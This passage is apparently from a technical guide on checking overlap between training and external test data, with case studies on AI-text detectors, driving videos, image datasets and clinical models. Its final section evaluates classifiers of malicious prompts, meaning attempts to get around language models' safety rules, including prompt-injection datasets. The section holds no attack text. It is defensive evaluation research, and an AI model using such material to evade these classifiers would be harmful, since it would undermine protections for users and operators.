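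El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, made a fairer comparison. They trained simple classifiers on 284 measurable text features, such as vocabulary richness. For each of ten datasets, they trained one classifier on that dataset and another on the other nine, then tested both on that dataset. This is close to the test-to-test comparison in WILDS, and most of the surprising gains disappear. Training on the other datasets lowered macro F1 in nine of the ten cases, and the average fell from 0.903 to 0.800. The exception was SciGen, a set of scientific texts, where macro F1 rose from 0.913 to 0.925.

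El Attar and colleagues did the same for seven families of language model. Only OpenAI's was easier to detect after they left it out of training, and its score rose from 0.555 to 0.610. They infer that OpenAI's models share linguistic markers with other models, so a detector can learn these markers from those models. The amount of training data may also matter, since the held-out classifiers learned from six families instead of one. The same advantage could explain the small gain on SciGen.

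Their largest reversal came from a test on four additional datasets, with AI-written texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. A classifier that used only three measures of vocabulary richness scored about 0.78 in-domain and 0.894 on the new datasets. They take this as a sign that vocabulary richness is an especially robust signal. That may be true, but the external set has two generators, compared with thirty in the in-domain set, so it may simply be easier for this classifier. Training the same classifier on the new datasets would help settle the question.

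Three of these four datasets, which count as unseen text domains, closely resemble datasets in the training data. CNN/Daily Mail contains news, like XSum; IMDb contains reviews, like Yelp; and PubMed contains scientific writing, like SciGen. Only DialogSum, a collection of dialogues, is clearly a new genre. The result is therefore mostly evidence about new sources and generators.

The balance of human and AI texts probably also explains much of the apparent difference in difficulty between two of El Attar and colleagues' tests. Macro F1 averaged only 0.602 when they left out one text dataset and one model family at a time, against 0.811 for the full set of features on the four new datasets. They conclude that some combinations are much harder than the overall external score indicates. But average recall, which gives both classes equal weight however common they are, was almost the same in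 the two tests, at 0.808 and 0.812.

### Other reasons for a high external score

Cleaner labels raise a score even if the model is no better. Suppose that 6% of the in-domain labels are wrong but only 1% of the external ones, and that a yes-or-no classifier's actual accuracy is 95% on both sets. If its errors are independent of the label errors, it will score 89.6% in-domain and 94.1% externally. A test set can also be easier for several reasons at once. PDBbind's core set, for example, has more reliable measurements and smaller ligands.

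Labels can also fail to match between datasets. In Pokharel and Agrawal's study, BERT trained on IMDb film reviews got 90% right on IMDb and 87% on Yelp, but 17% on SST2, another set of film reviews. With two equally common labels, guessing would get 50%, and reversing the model's answers would get 83%. The most likely explanation is that the positive and negative labels were swapped, which is a reason for some caution about the study's other results.

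An external test set can produce a higher score than the in-domain one if its texts are longer or its generators are weaker. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, tested nine existing AI-text detectors on English texts from six genres. They scored the detectors from 0 to 100 with a variant of AUROC that counts only the range with few false alarms and a reasonable detection rate. On tweets, eight of the nine detectors scored zero. News was the easiest genre, although it was one of the harder ones in the Chinese benchmark, so a genre's difficulty doesn't carry over from one benchmark to another. Within a family of models, texts by the larger model were usually harder to detect.

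Generator size isn't a reliable guide, however. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the largest of the eleven generators and also one of the easiest to detect. Text from older generators doesn't guarantee an easy test either. Thorat and Caines trained ten detectors and tried them on AuTexTification, an external set of product reviews and news written partly by older models. With somewhat looser limits on false alarms, all ten detectors scored above 91 on their own test set, but none scored above 3 on AuTexTification, even though the training data included both genres. Thorat and Caines suspect that the drop came from how the generators were prompted, since most of their training texts imitated a human example and AuTexTification's didn't.

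Small samples can produce a gap in either direction by chance. If the developers in the four-genre example had 250 in-domain texts per genre and 1,000 external ones, the composition effect of 8.2 points would have a standard error of about 1.0, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it. The shift loss of 2.2 points would have a standard error of about 1.3 and could be due to chance.

### When the source gives away the label

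The composition formula requires measuring how well a model does within each source or genre. This is impossible if all the positive items come from one source and all the negative ones from another. A model can then get a high score just by telling the sources apart.

The detectors that failed on AuTexTification did much better on another external set, of student essays, where the best scored 88.9. Thorat and Caines note that both their training data and this set include essays by learners of English. But the external set took its human essays from one dataset and its AI-written essays from another, so a detector that recognised the human essays as learners' English could have scored well without recognising AI writing. The training data also included AI-written essays in a learner's style, which should have discouraged this shortcut, but we can't tell from the external score whether it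 did.

A study of driving videos shows the problem more clearly. Self-driving car companies record far more video than people can watch, so they want software to pick out the unusual clips. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) trained a model to predict hidden parts of ordinary clips from the nuScenes dataset, using embeddings from an existing video model. They ranked new clips by how badly the model predicted them, on the theory that surprising clips are the ones worth reviewing.

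The main test had 64 clips, half of them worth reviewing. The metric was average precision, which finds, for each review-worthy clip, the share of review-worthy clips among all those ranked at least as high, then averages these shares. The model scored 0.89, compared with about 0.50 expected from random ranking.

However, 22 of the 32 review-worthy clips came from two other datasets, Waymo and BDD100K, while all 32 routine clips came from nuScenes. A method that could only recognise which dataset a clip came from would rank those 22 clips first and the remaining 42 at random, for an expected average precision of about 0.90. The model's result was almost exactly the same.

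Pavuluri and colleagues confirmed that scores from the trained predictor separated the datasets, with an AUROC of 0.965. A similar score that didn't use the predictor had an AUROC of 0.45, so the sensitivity to the dataset came from training on nuScenes. Reweighting couldn't have corrected the result, because Waymo and BDD100K contributed no routine clips to compare with. DISDE would also have had trouble, because a simple classifier could tell the datasets apart perfectly from the embeddings, which leaves no shared material.

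Pavuluri and colleagues then tested the same model on 83 clips that all came from nuScenes, of which 20 were worth reviewing. Its average precision was 0.29, compared with about 0.24 for random ranking. With only 20 review-worthy clips, the test could have missed a weak signal, but not one nearly as strong as 0.89 had suggested. The embeddings did contain useful information, since a simple classifier trained on labelled clips reached 0.50. Drawing both review-worthy and other clips from every dataset would have exposed the problem in the original test, but they had the necessary labels only for nuScenes.

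## Checking the data for overlap

Researchers found most of the overlap described so far by comparing datasets directly, often long after others had begun reporting scores on them. It is better to compare the datasets before testing a model, and to use several checks, because each one misses some kinds of overlap.

| Check | What it needs | What it gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing provenance | Documentation and identifiers | The original sources of each dataset | Undocumented or renamed sources |
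| Searching for repeated items | All items in both datasets | Pairs of identical or similar items | Heavily rewritten items, shared genres |
| Labelling sources and genres | Labels for both datasets | Coverage | Differences within a genre |
| Training a domain classifier | Samples of both datasets | How separable the datasets are | The reason they are separable |
| Measuring nearest-neighbour distance | Embeddings of both datasets | How close test items are to training items | Similarities that the embedding doesn't capture |

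### Tracing each dataset to its sources

The researcher first lists where each dataset's items came from, using its paper, documentation and download page. If a source is another dataset, the researcher lists its sources too, continuing back to the original websites, archives or hospitals. Any name on both the training list and the external list is a shared source. When items carry identifiers, like the barcodes on TCGA slides, the researcher can also match individual patients, papers or web pages.

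Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report an unusually thorough check for overlap in *OMNIVCBENCH*. Their benchmark has 6,077 questions about figures in cell-biology papers, and they also released 548,450 similar training examples. They compared the titles and DOIs (permanent publication identifiers) of the 1,080 papers behind the benchmark with those of the 33,802 papers behind the training examples, and found no paper in both groups. They also looked for nearly identical titles. The closest pair had a similarity of 0.89, just below their threshold of 0.90, and turned out to be two different studies.

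However, the training and benchmark questions both come from OmniScience, a collection of scientific figures, and were written through the same process. A model trained on these examples is therefore tested on new papers from a familiar source. Checking for duplicate papers can't reveal this, but it is clear from the documentation. The shared source helped little here. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the full training set raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 33.8% to 34.3%, which could be chance. The better of two fine-tuned versions, trained on 100,000 of the examples, reached 35.8%.

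Researchers can also use the source of data to decide what to collect for training. In *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a program browse the web and write practice tasks for models that search with text and images. They blocked the benchmarks' project pages and Hugging Face, a site that hosts many datasets. Afterwards they confirmed that the training data shared no web addresses with the eight benchmarks they used.

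Such a check can't detect the same photograph at a different address. Tracing in general is limited by the quality of the documentation, and a dataset described as "images from the web" could share most of its sources with another. An archive may also contain copies of other datasets, as the TBX11K download did.

### Searching for repeated items

The next check needs the items themselves. Identical items are easy to find with a hash, a short code computed from a text or file. Identical inputs always give the same code, so researchers can look for matching codes instead of comparing every pair in full. For text, they first remove trivial differences, such as those in capital letters and spacing. For images, hashing the decoded pixels is best, because two files can hold the same picture but differ in their embedded details. Neither audit found an exact copy.

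To find texts with small changes, researchers split each one into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of n-grams in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Huang and colleagues looked for questions with a similarity of at least 0.70 and found none. Li and colleagues looked for a similarity of at least 0.80 or a containment (the share of one text that appears in the other) of at least 90%. They compared three-word runs for questions and five-word runs for figure captions, and also found no matches.

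Finding no copies is informative only if the search would have detected any that existed. Li and colleagues tested their search on texts they had altered, using 500 alterations for each kind of change. When one word was replaced, the search recognised every caption but only 87.8% of questions, probably because the questions were shorter. A 20-word question has 18 three-word runs, and replacing a word in the middle changes three of them. The two versions then share 15 of 21 distinct runs, giving a similarity of 0.71, which is below the threshold of 0.80. A question needs about 29 words to reach the threshold after such a change. Short test questions therefore require a lower threshold and more reading by hand.

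Images need a different method because resizing or recompressing a picture changes most of its pixels. A perceptual hash reduces a picture to a coarse pattern of light and dark, stored as a string of bits. Similar pictures get similar strings, so researchers look for overlap by counting the bits that differ.

Comparing image hashes produces many false alarms. Li and colleagues compared 4,428 benchmark images with 327,601 training images and flagged pairs whose hashes differed by at most 6 bits. With a single hash, they got 22,768 candidate pairs, involving 606 benchmark images, or about one in seven. When they required two different hashes to agree, 45 pairs remained, and none was a real duplicate. Microscope images and charts often have the same general layout, which is enough to produce a match. Huang and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 8 bits and got 51 candidates, all false positives.

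These results cast doubt on overlap figures that nobody has checked by eye, such as the number of flagged chest X-rays in the tuberculosis study by Akhtar and colleagues. If most of those X-rays were also false alarms, it is less surprising that removing them did not lower the external scores.

Li and colleagues also tested their image search on altered pictures, 300 for each kind of change. It found every picture they had recompressed or shrunk to half size, 97.7% of those they had brightened and 95.0% of those they had cropped by 2%. But researchers may reuse a single panel from a larger figure, which removes far more than 2%, and the test didn't include this. Li and colleagues sensibly describe their datasets as having "no confirmed overlap" rather than claiming that they are free of leaks.

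Embeddings can find items that share content but little wording, such as the olympiad problem that reappeared in IMO-AnswerBench with a genie added. The researcher retrieves the closest training items for each test item and has to read them, because most only share a topic with the test item. With large datasets, a language model can judge the matches first, as in the search of Olmo 3's training data, but someone should measure its error rate by hand.

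*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) examines very similar pairs of pictures, with one picture from ImageNet and the other from a dataset that researchers use as out-of-distribution test data. Most of the pairs shown only look alike, but one pair, from ImageNet and the Places dataset, is the same photograph of an igloo saved twice. Only 73% of the colour values match exactly, so a pixel hash would have missed the duplicate, although a perceptual hash would probably have caught it.

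### Measuring coverage

After removing the duplicates, the researcher can measure domain overlap. The most direct way is to label the source and genre of the items in both datasets and compute coverage, the share of external items whose domains also appear in the training data.

Write $w_g$ for the share of genre $g$ in the training data and $v_g$ for its share in the external set. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{g:\,w_g > 0} v_g.$$

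It is easy to confuse coverage with shared mass, which measures how similar the two mixtures are:

$$\text{shared mass} = \sum_g \min(w_g, v_g).$$

Suppose the training data are split equally among news, encyclopaedia text, forum posts and fiction, as in the AI-text classifier example. The table compares the external set from that example with one that is half recipes.

| | Training data | News and encyclopaedia set | Set with recipes |
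|---|---|---|---|
| News | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| Encyclopaedia | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Forum posts | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Fiction | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Recipes | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Shared mass** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Coverage** | | **1.0** | **0.5** |

Both external sets have a shared mass of 0.5, so by that measure they are equally far from the training data. But every genre in the first set appears in the training data, while half of the second set comes from genres that don't. The first set's shared mass is low only because the training data also include forum posts and fiction, which don't make the news reports any less familiar. Coverage is therefore the right measure for deciding whether a score is evidence about new genres. Shared mass is still useful as a warning that the training and test mixtures differ, which can produce a composition effect.

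Coverage should be computed separately for sources and genres. For a model trained on CNN/Daily Mail, for example, the BBC-based dataset NLQuAD has a genre coverage of 1.0 but a source coverage of 0.

Labelling a random sample of a few hundred items is usually enough for the external set, but in a large training set it can miss whole genres. If recipes make up 0.1% of a billion training documents, there are a million of them, yet a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none. It is safer to search the training data for each genre in the external set, for instance by training a classifier to recognise recipes and reading the documents it scores highest. A classifier threshold as strict as those Mayilvahanan and colleagues used to sort pictures would make the genre look much rarer than it is.

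The formula counts a genre as covered even if the training data contain only one example of it. It isn't obvious how many examples are enough, so it helps to report the number of training items in each external genre, or to compute coverage at several minimum counts. The genre labels also have to be specific enough. If "news" includes both sports reports and court reports, coverage can be 1.0 even though the model was trained on only one of them.

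### Training a classifier to separate the datasets

A domain classifier can pick up differences between datasets that genre labels miss, because genre labels only capture differences the researcher thought to look for. The researcher takes equal numbers of items from the training data and the external set, labels each item with the dataset it came from, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its error rate on the rest.

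Researchers often convert this error rate, $\epsilon$, into the proxy A-distance,

$$\hat{d}_A = 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

Guessing gives an error of 0.5 and a distance of 0, while perfect separation gives a distance of 2. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the procedure with a linear classifier and with a small neural network. In both cases, the error must be measured on items the classifier didn't train on.

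That condition matters because a classifier can memorise which dataset each item came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) split one image collection at random into three "datasets". A neural network trained on up to 10,000 pictures from each, without random alterations to the pictures, classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Running the same test on a random split of the training data is a good control for any domain classifier. If accuracy on held-out items is well above chance in this control, something is wrong with the procedure.

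The proxy A-distance doesn't measure coverage. In the earlier example, a classifier that recognised only genres would do best by assigning news and encyclopaedia text to the external set and everything else to the training data. It would classify all the external items and half the training items correctly, for an overall accuracy of 75% and a distance of 1.0. The best accuracy for the set with recipes is also 75%. In general, the best genre-based classifier gives a distance of $2(1 - \text{shared mass})$, so the distance can't separate these two cases either.

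In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) note that when two datasets draw on the same sources in different proportions, a classifier tends to assign each source to whichever dataset has more of it. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting accuracy for evidence that one dataset contains new material.

### When the classifier does little better than chance

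If a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart has near-chance accuracy, this suggests that the datasets are alike. In that case, even a good external score is little evidence of how well the model will do on unfamiliar domains. Debray and colleagues use this idea in medicine with a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the sample used to build a clinical model. Its inputs are the clinical model's predictors and the patient's outcome, and its AUROC shows how different the two groups of patients are.

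They tried it on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They built the model from 1,295 primary-care patients and tested it on three other groups.

| Patients | Setting | Membership model's AUROC | Clinical model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development sample | Primary care | – | 0.79 |
| Validation 1 | Primary care | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Validation 2 | Primary care | 0.71 | 0.82 |
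| Validation 3 | Secondary care | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Debray and colleagues consider the first validation mainly a test of reproducibility because its patients were so similar to the original ones. The other two groups were more distinct, so the good results there are better evidence that the model transfers. The care setting alone would have been a poor guide to similarity, since one of the primary-care groups was slightly easier to separate from the original patients than the secondary-care group.

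The clinical model did better on the two less similar groups than on its own development sample, which is another composition effect. Debray and colleagues had expected this because the predicted risks in those groups were more spread out, which makes high-risk and low-risk patients easier to separate.

However, a low membership score doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In the first validation group, 16% of patients had a clot, compared with 22% in the development sample, and the model's predicted risks were systematically too high. A membership model also uses only the variables in the data. In the third group, the predicted risks were too low, and Debray and colleagues suspect that important predictors were missing from the data.

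A near-chance result can also mean that the classifier was too weak. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) points out that this kind of distance depends on the capacity of the family of classifiers. For example, Mansour and Heckel collected answers to the same prompts from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a 160-million-parameter language model to tell them apart. Its error rate was 48.7%, for a proxy A-distance of about 0.05, so the answers seemed practically identical. A classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 30%, for a distance of 0.8.

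The amount of training data matters as well. Liu and He trained an image classifier to tell which of three real datasets a picture came from. It got 43% right when trained on 10,000 unaltered pictures per dataset, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, and about 85% when trained on a million per dataset with random alterations. Before concluding that two datasets are alike, a researcher should try a stronger classifier and more data, and check whether accuracy is still rising.

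### When the classifier is highly accurate

A classifier trained to tell the external set from the training data will use any consistent difference between them, including ones unrelated to content, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the external set comes from a new domain.

Liu and He used three large, varied datasets: YFCC, which contains pictures from the photo site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned pictures from across the web. Twenty machine-learning researchers tried to tell which dataset a picture came from. They could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, but averaged only 45.4% accuracy. The neural network got 84.7%, and one with just 7,000 parameters got 72.4%.

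They repeated the test on all 20 combinations of three datasets out of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four were the ones with both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A shared source therefore made datasets harder to separate. But the network must still have found some difference between DataComp and LAION, because it got more than two-thirds right in three of those four combinations, and a classifier that couldn't separate the two at all would get at most two-thirds right.

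Liu and He argue that these differences mostly go beyond superficial traces of image processing. The network still got 75% to 81% right after they added noise, blurred the pictures or altered the colours. It had also learned something about content, since its internal features were somewhat useful for recognising objects in ImageNet.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found a simpler cue that these tests had missed, which is that the original sizes of the pictures tend to differ between datasets. Researchers resize all pictures to the same dimensions before training, but this leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures with no recognisable content and showed them to classifiers trained on the three datasets. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the classifiers assigned between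 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size common in CC, they assigned about half to CC.

They also shrank every picture to half the usual input size and enlarged it again, which lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. This disturbs the traces of the original resizing but also removes real detail, so not all of the drop is due to disturbing the traces.

To measure differences in content alone, they grouped the pictures into three clusters using features from DINOv2, an image model that is less sensitive to resolution. The best match between the clusters and the three datasets gave an accuracy of only 47%. They conclude that the datasets differ little in content, but this is probably too strong. Clustering finds the most prominent groups, perhaps people, products and landscapes, and these needn't correspond to datasets even if the datasets contain them in quite different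 proportions. A simple classifier trained on the same features reached 67%. The true difference in content is hard to measure, but it is clearly smaller than the original 85% implied.

The same problem arises with text. Mansour and Heckel compared C4 and FineWeb, two large training collections for language models. Both come from Common Crawl, and their developers filtered them in similar ways. The distances in the table follow from the accuracies.

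| Method | Accuracy | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, original text | 87.4% | 1.5 |
| Small language model, formatting removed | 72.4% | 0.9 |
| Word counts only | 63.5% | 0.5 |

Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% accuracy. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar formatting eliminated much of the difference between the two collections. In another collection, DCLM-Baseline, the program that extracted the text from web pages often put blank lines between sentences, which makes its texts easy to spot whatever their topic. For comparison, a classifier reached 98% accuracy on sources as different as computer code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. High accuracy can therefore come from an obvious difference in genre or from the choice of text-extraction software.

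Formatting can affect performance, though. Mansour and Heckel trained small language models on each collection and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 39.2 on FineWeb, compared with 34.4 for one trained on FineWeb itself. Two datasets from the same archive can differ enough to cause some shift loss even if neither contains a genre the other lacks.

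When a domain classifier is highly accurate, the researcher should remove formatting, bring images to a similar resolution and compression, and retrain the classifier. If accuracy falls to near chance, the datasets differed mainly in how they were processed. If it stays high, the researcher should run the classifier within a single genre, such as news, so that differences in genre mix can't raise its accuracy. Even a large remaining difference could reflect new topics, new sources or only a new time period, so the researcher still has to interpret it.

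### Comparing nearest-neighbour distances

A domain classifier compares whole datasets, but a researcher may also want to know which external items are unfamiliar. One way to find out is to embed each external item and find its nearest neighbour in the training data. The similarity between the two means little without a baseline from within the training data, because some embeddings give high similarities to almost any pair of items.

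De la Jara and colleagues show how to check for overlap using a similarity threshold. They were studying methods that detect pictures outside a model's known classes. The traditional test for ImageNet takes such pictures from four other datasets, which are supposed to be far from ImageNet. To check this, they split ImageNet's validation images into two halves of 25,000, with equal numbers from each class, and used one half as the reference set. For every picture in the other half, they found the similarity to its nearest neighbour in the reference set, and chose a threshold that 95% of these pictures passed. They then compared 5,000 pictures from each of the four other datasets with the same reference set.

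Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly distant pictures passed too. By this measure, they were about as close to ImageNet as its own pictures.

That doesn't mean the datasets are interchangeable, and De la Jara and colleagues explicitly don't claim they are. The threshold is lenient, because a picture passes if it is no more isolated than the most isolated 5% of ImageNet pictures. Comparing the full range of similarities is more informative. The result also doesn't estimate how many duplicates there are, since a picture can have a close neighbour without being a copy of it.

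To compare the held-back and external items fairly, the researcher must measure their distances to the same reference set, because a larger set gives every item a closer neighbour. The researcher should also remove near-duplicates from the training data first. PDBbind, for example, has so many close variants that its internal distances are very small, and almost any external set would look far away by comparison.

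The choice of embedding determines which items count as close. An embedding that mostly reflects the object in a picture can miss a shared style, as the pruning of CLIP's training data showed. A large distance is a reason to inspect an item, but a small distance doesn't prove that the model has learned from that kind of item.

There is also no accepted threshold for when a test set is too similar to the training data. Pokharel and Agrawal checked how well four measures of similarity between training and test data tracked BERT's performance on twelve datasets. The most promising measure, the Wasserstein distance, tracked performance fairly consistently for ten of the twelve training sets. But this is weak evidence, because they estimated each similarity from only 20 training and 20 test items, and each correlation covers only three test sets. They leave setting a threshold to future work.

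### When the training data are closed

All of these checks need some access to the training data. For most large language models, outsiders have none, and even the developer of a new model often starts from one that another company trained on undisclosed data.

Li and colleagues checked OmniVCBench for items repeated from the training examples they had written, and Huang and colleagues did the same with their practice tasks. Both groups then fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, but neither audit covered the data that Qwen3-VL had already been trained on. The benchmark papers behind OmniVCBench appeared between 2011 and 2017, so a recent model's training data could well include them. The audits show that the new training data didn't introduce the test items, but they can't show that the finished models had never been trained on them.

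A search of part of the training data can also miss much of the overlap. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's questions each appear once in a corpus, scattered at random, and an auditor searches 1% of it. Even if the auditor recognises every copy in that 1%, the chance of finding none is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%.

A model's output can sometimes indicate which sources it was trained on. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier on text from three web collections and applied it to text generated by three language models, each trained on one of those collections. It identified the right collection 89% of the time, almost as often as for the original text. They also had two other models generate 2,048 texts each, starting every text from a random word or word fragment, and classified the texts to estimate the mix of sources in each model's training data. The estimates were roughly right for most sources.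 For a model that had trained on neither scientific papers from arXiv nor Stack Exchange posts, the classifier assigned almost no texts to either.

This method can only recognise sources that the researcher included in the classifier's training data, and it can't reliably find small ones. A source that made up 0.1% of the model's training data would account for about two of the 2,048 texts, so a few classification errors could easily hide it or make it seem present when it isn't. Chatbots are even harder to check, because after a random first word they tend to reply with something like an offer of help.

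For chatbots, Mansour and Heckel therefore compared answers to prompts from public datasets. Answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were much harder to tell apart on prompts from OpenHermes than on prompts from two other collections. They suggest that DeepSeek's developers may have fine-tuned their model on GPT-4o's answers to the OpenHermes prompts. To test whether this could make the answers so similar, they fine-tuned another model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. A classifier's accuracy at telling that model's answers from GPT-4o's fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. Their explanation is plausible, but the similarity could have other causes.

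In medicine, a developer who can't share patient records can still share summary statistics. Debray and colleagues note that the predictors' means and covariances (how they vary together) are enough to estimate a membership model, although summaries can hide subtle differences. A language-model developer could similarly publish the share of each source and genre in the training data, which would let outsiders estimate coverage without seeing the documents. Without such information, an outsider who finds no overlap should report which data the search covered and say that the test set's independence from the rest is unknown.

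## Retraining with a source or genre left out

Comparing an external test set with the training data can reveal shared sources and genres, but not how much the model's score depends on them. The most direct way to measure this is to remove the shared sources or genres from the training data, retrain the model and repeat the test. This requires access to the training data and enough computing power to train the model more than once.

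If the training data combine several datasets, researchers can leave out each one in turn, a procedure known as leave-one-dataset-out (LODO). For datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$ they train $K$ models. The model $f_{-i}$ learns from every dataset except $D_i$, and its left-out score is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}(f_{-i}, D_i),$$

where the metric might be accuracy or AUROC. They can report the $K$ scores separately, average them, or pool all the predictions into one score. The same procedure can leave out one source or one genre at a time instead.

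The left-out dataset must not influence any part of training, including the choice of settings. *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (2025) describes a strict procedure that uses 27 datasets. In each of 27 rounds, the researchers set one dataset aside and choose the settings by leaving out each of the other 26 in turn. Trying a single setting this way takes $27 \times 26 = 702$ training runs.

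Researchers usually divide the people in one dataset at random into training and test groups, and a model's score can depend on who lands in which group. LODO also avoids this source of chance, because a dataset can be left out in only one way. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) repeated the random division several times for models that recognise facial muscle movements in video. One model's F1 on the rarest movement ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 when only the division changed. But LODO on their five datasets yields only five scores, which is a small basis for predicting a sixth. F1 also depends on how common each movement is, which differs between datasets, so AUROC is worth reporting as well.

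### Reading three scores together

The AI-text classifier in the earlier example scored 87.0% in-domain and 93.0% on an external set of 60% news and 40% encyclopaedia text. Suppose its developers retrain it without news and test it on the external news, then retrain it without encyclopaedia text and test it on the external encyclopaedia text. If it gets 80% and 75% right, its left-out score on the whole external set is

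$$0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 75 = 78.0.$$

The model scored 93.0% on the external test set when its training data included those genres and 78.0% when they were left out. Both scores come from the same items, so differences in item difficulty can't explain the gap. Training on those genres raised the score by 15 points, and 78.0% is the better estimate for an unfamiliar genre. Comparing 78.0% with the in-domain score of 87.0% would understate the loss, because the external set is easier than the in-domain one.

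Other combinations would call for other explanations:

| In-domain | External | Left-out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 93% | 78% | The external score depends on familiar genres |
| 87% | 93% | 92% | The classifier can do without training on these genres |
| 87% | 70% | 69% | Training on these genres didn't help, perhaps because the external set has different labels or text generators |

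Researchers with only two datasets can train on each and test on both. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* with two collections of human and AI-written texts, PAN and COLING. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for two of their four detectors.

| Detector | Training data | PAN test set | COLING test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | PAN | 96.94 | 67.23 |
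| XGBoost | COLING | 78.56 | 78.53 |
| Logistic regression | PAN | 95.48 | 76.53 |
| Logistic regression | COLING | 82.84 | 75.50 |

XGBoost trained on PAN scored almost 30 points lower on COLING than on PAN. XGBoost trained on COLING scored only 78.53 on it, so about 11 points of the drop came from training on a different collection, and the other 18 came from COLING being harder. For logistic regression, the whole drop seems to come from COLING's difficulty, since the model trained on PAN did slightly better on COLING than the one trained on COLING.

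In the other direction, logistic regression trained on COLING did better on PAN than on its own test set. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may produce more robust detectors, or that COLING may simply be a harder test. Both could be true, but the scores fit the second explanation better. The detector scored 82.84 on PAN, well below the 95.48 of the version trained on PAN. About 64% of the texts in PAN's development set are AI-written, and with that mix, a detector that calls every text AI-written gets an F1 of 78. The four detectors trained on COLING scored only between 78 and 83.

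### Classifiers of malicious prompts

Companies that run language models often use a classifier to flag malicious prompts, such as attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Published classifiers score almost perfectly on prompts held out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much of that performance remains when a whole dataset is left out of training.

The study combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. For each prompt, Fomin recorded a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the text. He then trained a logistic regression on these numbers to separate malicious from benign prompts. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts randomly into five parts and uses each part once as test data, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. For leave-one-dataset-out (LODO)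 testing, Fomin merged two datasets that used the same instructions, which left 17.

| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the classifier ranked a random malicious prompt below a random benign one 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time when datasets were left out of training. The four language models also looked equally good in cross-validation, but their scores on the left-out datasets differed by up to 9 points.

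For the three models other than Llama, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use by comparing left-out accuracy, which makes the left-out scores slightly too high. But the pooled AUROC compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Some of the fall could come from this mismatch rather than from worse ranking within each dataset. Someone deploying a classifier would still face a similar problem, because they have to choose a threshold before seeing the new prompts. Fomin found that the usual threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 0.793 on the pooled predictions, while the best threshold, 0.01, gave 0.848.

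The size of the loss varied greatly between datasets. For the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared the Llama classifier's accuracy on those test sets with its accuracy when the dataset was left out of training. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points for jayavibhav, from 94.5% to 69.1%, but by only 1.2 points for safeguard. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of prompts, so small gaps mean little. The left-out results also depended on the language model. The classifier caught 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a wholly malicious dataset, when it used Llama's activations, and none of them when it used those of the smaller Qwen model. An average left-out score is therefore a poor guide to performance on any particular new dataset.

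### Datasets with only one label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five, including a collection of emails from the company Enron, contain only benign ones. As with the driving videos, a classifier can therefore label these prompts correctly just by recognising their source. This shortcut raises cross-validation scores because the test data come from the same datasets as the training data.

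The datasets are easy to recognise. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with a re-encoded version of Llama's activations and 89.1% with the raw activations, which the main classifier used. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

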